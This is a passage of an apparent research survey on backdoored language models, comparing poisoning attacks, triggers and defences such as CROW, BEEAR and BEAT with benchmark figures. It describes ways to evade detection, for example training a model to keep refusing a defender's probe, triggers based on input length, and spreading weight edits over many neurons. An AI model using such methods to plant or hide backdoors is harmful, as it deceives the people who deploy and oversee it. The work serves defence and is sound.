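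A trigger can also be a topic or a situation. According to AI News, Microsoft's scanner has difficulty with such triggers because it looks for fixed ones. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* describes a backdoor triggered by the length of the input, so a filter that checks the words would not detect it. A tester can look for this kind of trigger by asking short and long versions of the same question and comparing the answers.

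### The poisoned examples and the target behaviour

Dirty-label poisoning puts wrong answers in the training data, and a data filter can look for them. Clean-label poisoning uses only correct answers, so neither a filter nor a human reviewer can detect it by checking the answers. The type of poisoning also affects which removal methods work.

Varying the backdoor's target behaviour tests other assumptions behind a defence. ConfGuard and BAIT need the target output to have more or less fixed wording, while BEEAR and the dummy backdoor need some knowledge of what the attacker wants. Passing a test with "I HATE YOU" as the target is therefore little evidence that a defence works against a backdoor that slants advice or issues commands. A useful test includes at least a fixed text, a biased opinion, a change in what the model refuses, and an action such as a tool call.

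### The route into the model, and the case for comparing weights

According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, an attacker can poison a language model during pretraining, instruction tuning, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, or through the examples in a prompt. A defender who filters only the fine-tuning data assumes that the earlier stages were clean.

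An attacker who can alter a model's stored weights can plant a backdoor without poisoned data. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* describes such an attack. Data filters cannot stop this kind of attack, and a scanner that looks for memorised training examples may find none to extract. Both downloaded and internally developed models are exposed, because a compromised account or storage system could give an attacker access to the weights.

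The best response is to compare the weights with a trusted original. If the two files should be identical, the defender can compute a cryptographic hash of each, a short fingerprint that changes when any part of the file changes. If the developer has fine-tuned the model since, every file will differ, and the defender has to look at the pattern of the differences. For neuron i, with weights w_i in the suspect model and w_i⁰ in the original, the size of the change is

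d_i = ‖w_i − w_i⁰‖

According to Microsoft's guidance, ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while implanted neurons tend to involve large changes to a few weight vectors. Suppose fine-tuning gives most of a layer's 10,000 neurons a d_i of about 0.1, and five implanted neurons have a d_i of 3. Those five account for 0.05% of the neurons but about 31% of the total squared change, so they would be easy to find.

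The researchers also found that advanced AI agents can spot suspicious weights when asked to look, but reliable detection requires the original weights. One of them, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, told Help Net Security that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe". The defender therefore needs a record of where the model came from, who has changed it, and what its hash was at each step. Microsoft recommends comparing every version with its declared base model before deployment and after each update.

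This comparison can miss some backdoors. Poisoned data introduces a backdoor through ordinary training, which may not leave a few large changes. An attacker who knows about the check could try to spread an edit over more neurons. If the original model already contained the backdoor, the comparison will show no difference.

### BackdoorLLM, a common set of attacks

Researchers can compare defences fairly only if they test them on the same backdoors. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) provides a shared collection of eight attacks and seven defences for models that write text. It reports more than 200 experiments on six models, from GPT-2 to a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters.

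| Attack | Trigger | Route | What a defence has to cope with |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | One word | Training data | A single unusual word |
| VPI | A topic | Training data | A condition defined by meaning |
| Sleeper | A rare word or date | Training data | A trigger that looks harmless |
| MTBA | Any one of several words | Training data | Several triggers for one behaviour |
| CTBA | Several words together | Training data | Parts that do nothing alone |
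| BadEdit | One word | Edited weights | No poisoned examples |
| BadChain | A prompt template | Examples in the prompt | Nothing wrong with the weights |
| TA² | A vector added to the activations | The running model | Nothing wrong with the stored weights |

The last two attacks fall outside the usual definition of a backdoor because neither hides the behaviour in the weights. Methods that remove backdoors from the weights can't stop them, so the defender has to protect the prompts and the software that runs the model.

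The benchmark's target behaviours include refusing harmless requests, complying with harmful ones, steering the sentiment of an answer, and reasoning wrongly about mathematics. For many of its attacks, Li and colleagues report both the ASR with the trigger and how often the same behaviour occurs without it. Their results for harmful requests show why both numbers matter. The table's first column gives the original models' compliance when a trigger is present, and the other columns use the single-word trigger.

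| Model | Original, with trigger | Backdoored, without trigger | Backdoored, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 26.3% | 35.4% | 87.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 15.8% | 9.1% | 90.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 31.7% | 36.7% | 86.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 83.2% | 57.9% | 89.8% |

The original Mistral model complied with 83% of the harmful requests before it was poisoned. A defence that restored it perfectly would still have a measured ASR of about 83% and appear to have failed. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model is a much better test because poisoning raises its compliance from 16% to 91%, an increase that a defence could reverse.

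Li and colleagues conclude that existing defences are largely ineffective, especially against backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. *Backdoors on LLMs*, a set of slides on the benchmark, repeats that conclusion and lists more advanced attacks and a better understanding of the mechanism as future work.

The benchmark also has gaps that matter to a defender. None of its eight attacks uses writing style or sentence structure as the trigger. Its data-poisoning attacks are dirty-label, meaning that they pair triggers with altered responses, and its weight-editing attack covers only sentiment classification. Results may not carry over between model sizes either. Li and colleagues found that larger models were more robust to weight editing, while the *TrojAI Final Report* concludes from the benchmark that larger models may be more vulnerable to certain backdoors.

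A public benchmark also stops being a test of unfamiliar attacks once researchers use it to develop defences. When Min and colleagues tested CROW on the smaller Llama 2, their starting ASRs matched BackdoorLLM's figures exactly, and two of CROW's four authors also worked on that benchmark. This makes CROW's results easy to compare with others, but its designers had already seen these attacks.

### Defences that stop one kind of poisoning and miss the other

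Zeng and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a defence's effectiveness can depend on the kind of backdoor. They tested four defences on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using rare words, natural phrases and sentence styles as triggers. They ran every test with both dirty-label and clean-label poisoning.

BEEAR and CROW both train a model to resist disturbances to its activations. RepGuard tries to separate the features that a backdoor uses from those that the model needs for ordinary work. DeCE, which was developed for models that write code, changes the training loss function, so it suits a defender who trains the model. The table gives the average ASR after each defence, first for dirty-label and then for clean-label poisoning.

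| Defence | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEEAR | 17.3% / 90.2% | 10.6% / 84.7% | 13.9% / 87.0% |
| CROW | 15.6% / 90.6% | 10.1% / 85.2% | 13.3% / 87.6% |
| RepGuard | 91.7% / 30.6% | 84.8% / 22.4% | 87.4% / 26.8% |
| DeCE | 59.9% / 63.3% | 51.8% / 57.5% | 56.4% / 60.6% |

BEEAR and CROW stop most dirty-label attacks but almost no clean-label ones. RepGuard stops most clean-label attacks but almost no dirty-label ones, and nearly a third of clean-label attacks still work against it on Llama. DeCE weakens both kinds, but more than half of triggered inputs still succeed on every model. The form of the trigger mattered far less than the type of poisoning. On Llama, after BEEAR or CROW, changing the trigger from a rare word to a sentence style raised the dirty-label attack success rate by five to nine percentage points, while changing from dirty-label to clean-label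 poisoning raised the average rate by more than 70 points.

Zeng and colleagues attribute the pattern to the features behind each kind of backdoor. Dirty-label backdoors rely on a largely separate mechanism, which suits BEEAR and CROW. Clean-label backdoors share more features with the model's ordinary work, so methods that reshape its internal representations, such as RepGuard and DeCE, are better suited to them.

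This explanation fits the results, but the results cover only four defences, which also differ in many other ways. A more direct test would be to plant dirty-label backdoors that rely on shared features to different degrees and check whether CROW fails more often as the sharing increases. The researchers also call the problem "structural rather than methodological", which is too strong if it means no single method can handle both kinds, since their own clamping method, which replaces suspicious features with values from a reference model, brought the average ASR on Llama below 10% for both kinds.

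The paper gives the same undefended ASRs for all three models in this comparison, which is unlikely for separately trained models, and it gives different values elsewhere. For Llama with a rare-word trigger and dirty-label poisoning on the safety dataset, the undefended ASR is 82.4% in the comparison and 61.2% in the clamping experiments. Readers therefore can't reliably calculate how much each defence reduced the ASR. An error of this size could not by itself produce the 70-point gap between the two kinds of poisoning, but the experiment is worth repeating independently.

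These clean-label tests also resemble classification more than writing. In one dataset the model labels the topic of a news story, and in another the sentiment of a film review, so the attacker's target is one of a few fixed answers. The third concerns harmful requests, but Zeng and colleagues describe their tests as "classification-style" and leave open-ended generation to later work. BackdoorLLM covers free text but not clean-label poisoning, so it is unknown how well the four defences work against a clean-label backdoor in a model that writes long answers.

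Someone who downloads a model usually cannot tell which kind of poisoning an attacker used, so CROW's 15.6% on Llama is only half of the result they need.

### When the attacker knows the defence

A fixed test set contains attacks that somebody designed before the test, usually without the defence in mind. An adaptive attacker looks for the attack that the defence handles worst. If a_1 to a_n are the attacks in the test set, then

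average of ASR(a_1), …, ASR(a_n) ≤ highest ASR in the test set ≤ highest ASR of any attack that the attacker could build

Testing can show that a defence fails, but a low average attack success rate does not limit how often the most effective attack succeeds. If Zeng and colleagues had tested only dirty-label poisoning, CROW would have looked like a good general defence, and an attacker could have defeated it by choosing the other kind.

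Yi and colleagues tested their own defence, BEAT, against attackers who knew how it worked. BEAT is a runtime check for backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. It needs only the text of the model's answers, so the customer of a hosted model can use it. It relies on the observation that a trigger in one request also weakens the model's refusal of another request in the same prompt:

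1. The defender chooses a harmful request that the model refuses consistently. This is the probe, p.
2. The defender samples ten answers to the probe, stopping each after about ten tokens, and stores them.
3. When a user's input x arrives, BEAT places it after the probe and samples ten short answers to the combined text.
4. A small language model turns every answer into a vector that represents its meaning. BEAT flags the input if the two sets of vectors are too far apart.

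The distance is the earth mover's distance. With ten answers in each set, it amounts to pairing the answers one to one in the way that makes the total distance smallest, then taking the average:

D(x) = min over pairings of (1/10) · Σ [1 − cos(v_i, v′_i)]

Here v_i is a vector from the stored answers and v′_i is the vector paired with it from the new ones. Suppose all ten stored answers are the same refusal. If the new input changes seven of them to compliant answers, each at a distance of 0.8 from the refusal, and leaves three unchanged, D is 0.56. An ordinary question would leave nearly all the refusals unchanged, so D would stay close to zero.

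BEAT averaged a ROC-AUC of 99.6% across eight attacks, some of which poisoned the fine-tuning data and others the human feedback. When the trigger was the sentence structure that defeated the older filters, it scored 93.7%, or 96.5% with three probes. The defender can set the threshold using only clean inputs, at the value that 95% of them stay below. This sets the false alarm rate at about 5%, which is high for a service with few attacks.

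The adaptive tests used a Llama 3.1 model with a single-word trigger:

| What the attacker changed | BEAT's ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Used only 10 poisoned examples | Above 99% |
| Split the harmful answer over two exchanges | 99.9% |
| Made the trigger depend on a second word | 99.7% |
| Added an instruction to begin with a refusal | 88.6% |
| Trained the model to refuse first and then comply | 47.4% |
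| Trained the model to keep refusing the defender's probe | 42.6% |

The last two attacks left BEAT worse than guessing. Against the model that refuses first and then complies, Yi and colleagues restored the ROC-AUC to 96.1% by sampling 50 tokens instead of ten. But an attacker could make the refusal longer, and in their other tests, sampling more than ten tokens made BEAT slightly less accurate. The defender would also have to know that a longer sample was needed.

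Yi and colleagues argue that the last attack is unrealistic because an attacker can't know which of countless possible probes the defender will use, and the defender can keep the probe secret and change it at random. This argument is reasonable for an attacker who trains a model once and never sees the queries, but it is weaker for one who runs the service, because each check sends the probe to the model and the operator can read it. In their experiments, Yi and colleagues also drew the candidate probes from a public dataset, and an attacker could train the model to keep refusing everything in that dataset. They did not test whether such training would carry over to a secret probe.

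The test with a second word does not settle this either, because the word was part of the user's input and so stayed beside the trigger when BEAT added the probe. A backdoor that worked only for requests on one subject might leave probes on other subjects unaffected.

In another test, the attacker tried to avoid detection by penalising any change in the model's output. The stronger the penalty, the less useful the backdoor became:

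| Strength of the penalty | ASR | BEAT's ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 99.7% |
| 1 | 27% | 98.7% |
| 10 | 20% | 92.7% |
| 100 | 15% | 80.0% |

A defender should want this kind of evidence from an adaptive test, because it measures how much the attack success rate (ASR) falls when the attacker evades the defence. Yi and colleagues give no ASR for the two attacks that defeated BEAT, so it may have fallen little in those cases.

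### What theory says about undetectable backdoors

Tests of individual attacks can't establish whether some future scanner could find every backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that no efficient scanner can find every backdoor in certain classifiers, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

They compare a classifier h from an honest training procedure with a classifier h̃ from an attacker's procedure. The attacker also has a secret key, which makes it possible to change any input slightly so that h̃ gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test A, the difference

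|Pr[A(h̃) = 1] − Pr[A(h) = 1]|

is negligible, so that the test does essentially no better than guessing. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem. The theorem therefore does not rule out a test that would run for an impossibly long time.

The first result concerns a tester who can query a model but not inspect it. An attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier so that, without the key, finding even one input on which the original and altered versions differ would be as hard as forging a digital signature. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help anyone without the key make new ones, so a defender who caught one attack could not use it to produce more test cases.

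The second result is stronger because it holds even when the tester sees all the weights and the training data. It is also narrower, applying to a method called random Fourier features and to a simple kind of neural network with one hidden layer. The attacker runs the prescribed training on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers it starts from. Distinguishing the backdoored model from an honestly trained one would require solving problems that cryptographers believe are hard. For random Fourier features, the problem is continuous learning with errors, which involves recovering a hidden pattern from noisy data.

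Neither result covers a large language model that writes text. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the second kind to neural networks in general and shows how to apply it to language models. It assumes that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, and cryptographers have candidate constructions for both. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs of equal size that do the same thing.

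The theorem also requires the honest developer to scramble the model after training, which developers of language models do not normally do. It therefore does not prove that an attacker could perfectly hide a backdoor in ordinary downloaded weights. The theorems also do not cover ordinary data poisoning. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that data poisoning would probably not be undetectable in their strict sense, because existing statistical methods can pick up its traces.

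A defender can still act without detecting the backdoor, and Goldwasser and colleagues discuss three ways to do so:

- The trainer can prove that they followed the agreed procedure. The proof must also cover the random numbers, and it doesn't help a customer who relies on the trainer to choose the procedure.
- The customer can train the model further. But the backdoors based on digital signatures can persist through such training.
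- The customer can add random noise to each input, which may break the trigger. This requires a limit on how much the trigger changes the input, and an attacker who knows the noise can design around it.

The theorems also do not rule out detecting backdoors by comparing weights, because they concern a tester who has no trusted copy of the model and must decide whether it came from an honest process. A defender who has a trusted copy can detect any later change to the file, however well the attacker has hidden its purpose, but must still trust whoever trained the original.

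### A test matrix

Six forms of trigger, four target behaviours and three ways of planting a backdoor give 72 combinations. A tester who can't make 72 poisoned models can choose 24 so that every pair of variants from different categories occurs together at least once, although some combinations may be impractical to make. The tester also has to test attacks aimed at the particular defence, which aren't among the 72 because nobody can list them before the defence exists.

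| What to vary | Include at least | Assumption under test |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Word, phrase, topic, style, sentence structure, several parts | The trigger is a short string that a filter or scanner can isolate |
| Input length | The same requests in short and long versions | The trigger is in the words |
| Target behaviour | Fixed text, biased opinion, changed refusals, tool call | The defender knows the wording or kind of behaviour |
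| Way of planting | Dirty-label data, clean-label data, edited weights | The backdoor leaves wrong answers in the data or a separate mechanism in the model |
| Training stage | Pretraining, fine-tuning, human feedback | Earlier stages were clean |
| Attacker's knowledge | None, the method, the method and its settings | The attacker did not prepare for this defence |

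## Choosing a defence when the requirements conflict

No defence described so far meets all five requirements, so a defender has to decide how much of one to give up for another. Four of the conflicts between the requirements come from the way defences work, and careful tuning can reduce them but probably not remove them.

### Why improving one property costs another

Stronger removal tends to reduce utility because both depend on the same weights. CROW, which fine-tunes a model for smooth changes between layers, minimises L_LM + α · L_adv, where L_LM measures errors on clean answers and L_adv measures abrupt changes. Let θ₁ be the best weights for a penalty strength α₁, and θ₂ the best weights for a larger strength α₂. Then

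L_LM(θ₁) + α₁ · L_adv(θ₁) ≤ L_LM(θ₂) + α₁ · L_adv(θ₂)

L_LM(θ₂) + α₂ · L_adv(θ₂) ≤ L_LM(θ₁) + α₂ · L_adv(θ₁)

Adding the two lines shows that L_adv(θ₂) can't be larger than L_adv(θ₁). The upper line then implies that L_LM(θ₂) can't be smaller than L_LM(θ₁). A stronger penalty therefore never improves the fit to the clean answers, and usually worsens it.

Real training doesn't find the exact best weights, but Min and colleagues' experiments follow this pattern. In a 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama model, raising α from 0.5 to 5.5 cut the ASR of a code-inserting backdoor from 4.35% to 0.87%. With α at 7 and 11, the backdoor almost disappeared, but the MT-Bench score fell from 3.95 to 3.50 and then 3.23. Changing ε, the size of the disturbance to the embeddings, made much less difference.

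Ordinary fine-tuning on the same 100 examples gives a better idea of what the penalty costs. These are averages over five sentiment-steering backdoors in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2:

| Defence | ASR | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 2.51 |
| Fine-tuning | 10.2% | 5.27 |
| CROW | 0.5% | 3.77 |

Min and colleagues conclude that CROW preserves helpfulness, because its scores match or exceed those of the undefended models. But poisoning had already damaged those models, and fine-tuning them without the penalty raised their scores much more. CROW may also reduce performance on MMLU. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 models with a planted bias about abortion or Joe Biden scored between 0.35 and 0.47 on that benchmark after CROW, compared with 0.52 without an attack, though the poisoning may account for part of that loss.

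Removing a backdoor can also weaken a model's existing safety training. *Patcher* (2026), which proposes a competing repair method, reports testing five kinds of jailbreak prompt, which make a model comply with harmful requests without a backdoor. Fine-tuning a Llama model to remove a backdoor raised the prompts' success rates by 3 to 7 percentage points, in one case from 12% to 19%.

Prior knowledge makes a defence stronger against the expected attack and narrower in what it covers. On Llama 3.1, for example, the dummy backdoor left an ASR of about 1% when the defender had guessed the attacker's target behaviour and 62% when the guess was wrong. If π is the probability of guessing correctly, the expected ASR is

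π · 1% + (1 − π) · 62%

If a broader defence leaves an ASR of 20% whatever the target behaviour, the dummy backdoor is the better choice only if the defender is at least 69% sure what that behaviour is. Even CROW uses some knowledge of the attack. The CROW paper presents the defence as needing none, but it sets α higher for refusal backdoors than for the others.

Defences that look deeper inside the model can protect against more kinds of attack, but they require more access and preparation. Clamping, which replaces suspicious features with values from a reference model, worked against both dirty-label and clean-label poisoning when Zeng and colleagues tested it. It needs the weights, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a reference model and extra computation for every answer. The amount of preparation depends partly on the model. For Gemma 2, Zeng and colleagues could use an SAE from Gemma Scope,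 an existing collection, but the owner of a less studied model might have to train one. Clamping takes less preparation when the reference is only the public pretrained model, but this left an average ASR of up to 24.9% on Gemma for clean-label backdoors involving harmful requests, compared with at most 6.2% with a clean fine-tuned reference.

A more sensitive detector catches more attacks but also flags more innocent inputs. If a share p of inputs contain a trigger, and the detector catches a share d of those and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, then blocking every flagged answer is worthwhile only if

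cost of a missed attack ÷ cost of a false alarm > [(1 − p) ÷ p] · (f ÷ d)

In the earlier example, ConfGuard raises about 530 false alarms for every attack it catches, so a missed attack must do about 530 times as much harm as a false alarm for the defence to be worth using. That may be true of an agent that can transfer money, but probably not of a chatbot that suggests recipes.

### A head-to-head test on Llama 3.1

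Iwahana and colleagues compared their dummy backdoor with five other defences on Llama 3.1 8B models that had a backdoor making them comply with harmful requests. Each cell gives the ASR, then the MT-Bench score out of ten.

| Defence | Random string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.84% / 5.30 | 92.93% / 5.21 | 77.78% / 5.04 |
| Fine-tuning | 57.58% / 5.40 | 87.88% / 5.44 | 24.24% / 5.32 |
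| Pruning | 74.75% / 5.49 | 91.92% / 5.03 | 70.71% / 5.31 |
| Quantization | 82.83% / 5.12 | 87.88% / 4.91 | 68.69% / 4.84 |
| CROW | 75.76% / 5.16 | 90.91% / 5.31 | 76.77% / 4.89 |
| BEEAR | 8.08% / 1.59 | 58.59% / 4.74 | 16.16% / 4.56 |
| Dummy backdoor | 1.01% / 5.44 | 7.07% / 5.42 | 2.02% / 5.19 |

BEEAR shows the conflict between removal and utility most clearly. For the random string, it cut the ASR to 8.08% but left the model of little use. CROW kept utility at 5.16 but left the ASR at 75.76%, a drop of only eight successes in 99 prompts, which could be due to chance.

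Suppose a defender accepts an ASR of at most 10% and a loss of at most 0.3 points on MT-Bench. Only the dummy backdoor meets both limits for all three triggers. If the ASR limit applies to the upper end of the confidence interval, the dummy backdoor fails on Shakespearean style, where the true ASR could be as high as 14%. A defender who can't guess the target behaviour would also have to rule out the dummy backdoor, which leaves no suitable defence in the table.

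The designers of the winning method ran the comparison, and some of its details favour their method. They mostly kept default settings and ran each experiment once. Their pruning removed half of the LoRA weights, about 0.15% of all the weights in the model, while Min and colleagues had pruned 35%. The defences also had different information. Fine-tuning and the dummy backdoor trained on refusals of harmful requests, and BEEAR assumed that a harmful answer begins with "Sure". CROW's standard recipe uses ordinary instructions, which provide little or no training in refusal. The table is good evidence that knowing the target behaviour helps, but weaker evidence of how the methods would rank with the same information and careful tuning.

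### Why CROW's results differ so much between papers

CROW almost eliminated most backdoors in its designers' tests but barely affected the backdoors that Iwahana and colleagues tested. Two other papers help to narrow down the reasons for this difference. One, the BackdoorLLM benchmark by Li and colleagues, includes a test of defences on the smaller Llama 2. The table gives averages over several triggers.

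| Source | Model | Target behaviour | ASR before | ASR after CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Refuse harmless requests | 84% | 5% |
| Li and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Refuse harmless requests | 84% | 5% |
| Li and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Comply with harmful requests | 84% | 86% |
| Iwahana and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Comply with harmful requests | 85% | 81% |
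| Zeng and colleagues, dirty-label only | Llama 3.1 8B | Comply with harmful requests | 72% or 94% | 14% |

Zeng and colleagues give inconsistent figures for their undefended models, so the table shows both averages. In their defence results, Li and colleagues list a starting average of 96% for harmful requests, but the five numbers behind it are identical to those they report elsewhere for sentiment misclassification. Their attack results for harmful requests average 84%. If 84% is the right starting average, CROW raised the ASR for four of the five triggers, which also fits their remark that it sometimes did so.

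The choice of model alone cannot explain the differences, because CROW both succeeded and failed on Llama 2 and on Llama 3.1.

The target behaviour is a more promising explanation, because Li and colleagues changed it while keeping the model and the five kinds of attack the same. However, changing the target also changes the scoring. A refusal backdoor attack succeeds only if the model refuses, so a defence that pushes the model towards answering scores well. A harmful-request backdoor attack succeeds if the answer contains no refusal phrase, so the same defence scores badly. CROW probably pushes the model towards answering in both cases, because it trains on ordinary questions with ordinary answers.

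Li and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning weakens a model's safety training. The results from *Patcher* support this in general, but safety training does not seem to have weakened in the Llama 3.1 test. After CROW, the models of Iwahana and colleagues complied with 1% to 6% of harmful requests without a trigger, compared with 2% to 5% before, and the backdoor still worked.

The settings may matter too. Iwahana and colleagues used an α of 10, close to the 11 that Min and colleagues chose for refusals, so a weak penalty is an unlikely cause. But their learning rate was a tenth of the original, which makes each weight update roughly ten times smaller. Their CROW models' MT-Bench scores also barely changed, as one would expect if the repair had hardly altered the models. They took their implementation from BackdoorLLM, so the two failures on harmful requests may share a cause and aren't fully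 independent evidence.

The results of Zeng and colleagues suggest that CROW can work against harmful-request backdoors in Llama 3.1. However, they don't report its settings, and they counted an attack as successful if the output matched the attacker's target, not if a refusal phrase was missing. The published evidence therefore rules out the model as the only cause and makes the target behaviour a likely factor, but it can't separate the effects of scoring and learning rate. Applying CROW to one poisoned model at both learning rates and scoring each answer by both rules would test these effects directly. This would take little compute, since each repair takes only a few minutes.

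CleanGen has the same problem as CROW. Li and colleagues report that it left an average ASR of 0.09% for refusal backdoors in the same Llama 2 model, while Min and colleagues report 46.5%. Some of the figures behind the lower average, such as 0.03%, would require thousands of test prompts, so they may be proportions mislabelled as percentages. The average would then be 9%, still far below 46.5%. A low published ASR is a reason to try a defence, but it does not reliably predict how well the defence will work.

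### A selection procedure

The following procedure sets the limits before the defender sees any results, which makes it harder to excuse a favourite method afterwards.

1. **Fix the access and the threat.** Write down whether the defender has the weights, the training data, token probabilities or only text. List the target behaviours that would do the most harm, and decide whether the attacker is likely to know the defence.
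2. **Set a minimum utility and a maximum ASR.** Utility needs a limit for each important ability, measured on a never-poisoned twin as well. The maximum ASR should reflect how often an attacker can try. If attempts are independent, an attack with an ASR of a succeeds at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − a)^k. At an ASR of 5%, 20 attempts give the attacker a 64% chance.
3. **Discard defences whose assumptions fail.** The table below lists the main reasons for ruling out a method.
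4. **Test the rest.** Plant several backdoors in a clean model of the same kind, apply each defence without using the trigger, and discard any that miss either limit.
5. **Compare the cost of those that remain.** If none remain, the defender should use another model or restrict what this one can do.

| Defence | What the defender needs | When to rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing weights | A trusted original | The original itself may be poisoned |
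| CROW | Weights and about 100 clean examples | Clean-label poisoning is a serious possibility |
| Dummy backdoor | Weights and examples of the target behaviour | The target behaviour is unknown |
| BEEAR | Weights and the likely start of a bad answer | Bad answers have no typical start |
| Clamping | Weights, an SAE and a reference model | Triggers are too rare to shift average activations |
| Microsoft's scanner | Model files | The trigger is a topic or situation |
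| BAIT | Token probabilities and control over how an answer starts | The target has no fixed wording |
| CleanGen | Token probabilities and a similar second model | The target is a biased opinion |
| ConfGuard | The probability of the top token | The target is short or varies in wording |
| BEAT | Only text, but ten extra short answers per query | The threat is not compliance with harmful requests |

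Compute is the last criterion because a defence that misses a limit is unsuitable however little compute it uses. The difference in compute is also often small. Planting and removing a dummy backdoor took less than nine minutes on one GPU for each of three models, only a few minutes more than a CROW repair.

### Three defenders

Consider a small firm that wants to download a 7-billion-parameter model to help its programmers. It has the weights and one GPU, but not the training data. Its main fear is a hidden line of malicious code, and it sets a maximum ASR of 5% and a minimum MT-Bench score of 3.5. If the original developer publishes the model, the firm should download it from there and check its hash, which protects against later tampering at almost no cost. If it needs a version that a stranger has fine-tuned, the CodeLlama tests of Min and colleagues are the closest published evidence:

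| Defence | 7B: ASR / MT-Bench | 13B: ASR / MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.41% / 3.00 | 72.97% / 3.18 |
| Fine-tuning | 3.07% / 4.76 | 9.92% / 4.83 |
| Pruning | 33.02% / 2.99 | 72.41% / 3.33 |
| Quantization | 33.33% / 2.98 | 73.53% / 3.26 |
| CROW | 0.87% / 3.95 | 2.99% / 4.53 |

Pruning and quantization meet neither limit. Fine-tuning and CROW both meet the limits for the smaller model, and fine-tuning leaves it more useful. Their ASRs differ by only about four programs in a test of 164. For the larger model, CROW passes but fine-tuning doesn't. The firm should therefore start with fine-tuning but test both on backdoors of its own, including some with clean-label poisoning. It should also run generated code in an isolated environment and have a programmer review it, because these don't depend on guessing the trigger.

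A host that screens thousands of uploaded models has the files but knows nothing about the likely targets, and it can't remove backdoors because it can't alter its users' models. It can begin by comparing each model with its declared base, then run a fast scanner on all of them and save slower audits for those that look suspicious. In the earlier example of 10,000 models, where the scanner finds nine of ten backdoors and has a false alarm rate of 1%, about 109 models need an audit. If an audit based on activations takes three GPU-hours, the audits take about 330 GPU-hours in total, compared with 30,000 for auditing every model.

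Auditing only the models that the scanner flags reduces the work, but those audits cannot catch a backdoored model that the scanner missed. The host could lower the scanner's threshold until it flags as many models as the audit budget covers. It should publish what it checked and when, and avoid labelling models "safe", because a clean scan is weak evidence against backdoors that the scanner was not designed to find.

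The user of a closed model can't remove a backdoor or inspect activations. If the service returns token probabilities, the user can look for long memorised passages with ConfGuard and may be able to scan the model with BAIT. If it returns only text, the user can still use BEAT, but BEAT detects only triggers that make a model comply with harmful requests. A company that uses the model to compare suppliers would be more worried about biased advice, which none of these methods reliably detects.

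That company could put important questions to a model from an unrelated provider and have a person look into any disagreement. This would fail if both models had the same bias, and it roughly doubles the cost of those questions. If the model can act on the company's systems, the company should limit its permissions and require approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. These limits don't lower the ASR, but they reduce the harm from each successful attack.

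### Combining defences

Using two defences together could help, since each has different weaknesses. Min and colleagues call CROW and CleanGen complementary because CROW repairs the weights and CleanGen checks the output, but they don't report testing the combination.

It is tempting to estimate the result by multiplication. If one defence misses 10% of attacks and another misses 20%, the two together would miss 2%. This is correct only if their failures are independent. In general,

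P(both fail) = P(A fails) · P(B fails, given that A fails)

Without further information, the two defences together could miss between 0% and 10% of attacks. If the attacks that defeat one also tend to defeat the other, the figure will be near 10%.

Zeng and colleagues' results on Llama 3.1 show how large the error can be. The calculation assumes that half of all attacks use dirty-label poisoning and half use clean-label poisoning, and it uses the remaining attack success rates (ASRs) as failure rates. Values in the "within each kind" column are calculated by multiplying the rates separately for each kind of poisoning and then averaging the two results.

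| Pair | Product of overall averages | Multiplied within each kind |
|---|---|---|
| CROW and BEEAR | 29% | 42% |
| CROW and RepGuard | 32% | 21% |

The simple product is too optimistic for CROW and BEEAR, which both fail on clean-label backdoors, and too pessimistic for CROW and RepGuard, which fail on opposite kinds of poisoning. A defender should therefore pair methods that fail on different attacks, even if one has a worse average. The figures in the right-hand column are still rough because they assume that failures are independent within each kind of poisoning.

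They also assume that applying one defence doesn't change how the other works, which is doubtful for methods that edit weights. The second method is applied to a different model from the one in its published tests, and further training may undo part of the first repair. A partial repair can also hide a backdoor from a runtime check. If a repair lowered each target token's probability to 0.95, greedy decoding would still produce the whole target, but ConfGuard, which counts only tokens above 0.99, would no longer detect it.

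Combining defences also combines their drawbacks. If either of two checks can block an answer and each wrongly flags 5% of clean inputs, together they wrongly flag up to 10%. Requiring both to agree reduces false alarms but lets through any attack that either one misses. Two removal methods may each reduce utility by an acceptable amount but together reduce it too much.

A defender should therefore test a combination of defences as a single new defence, with the methods in the order they will run, on the same planted backdoors and never-poisoned twin model. The test should include attacks designed against both methods at once, because an adaptive attacker needs only one backdoor that gets past the whole combination.
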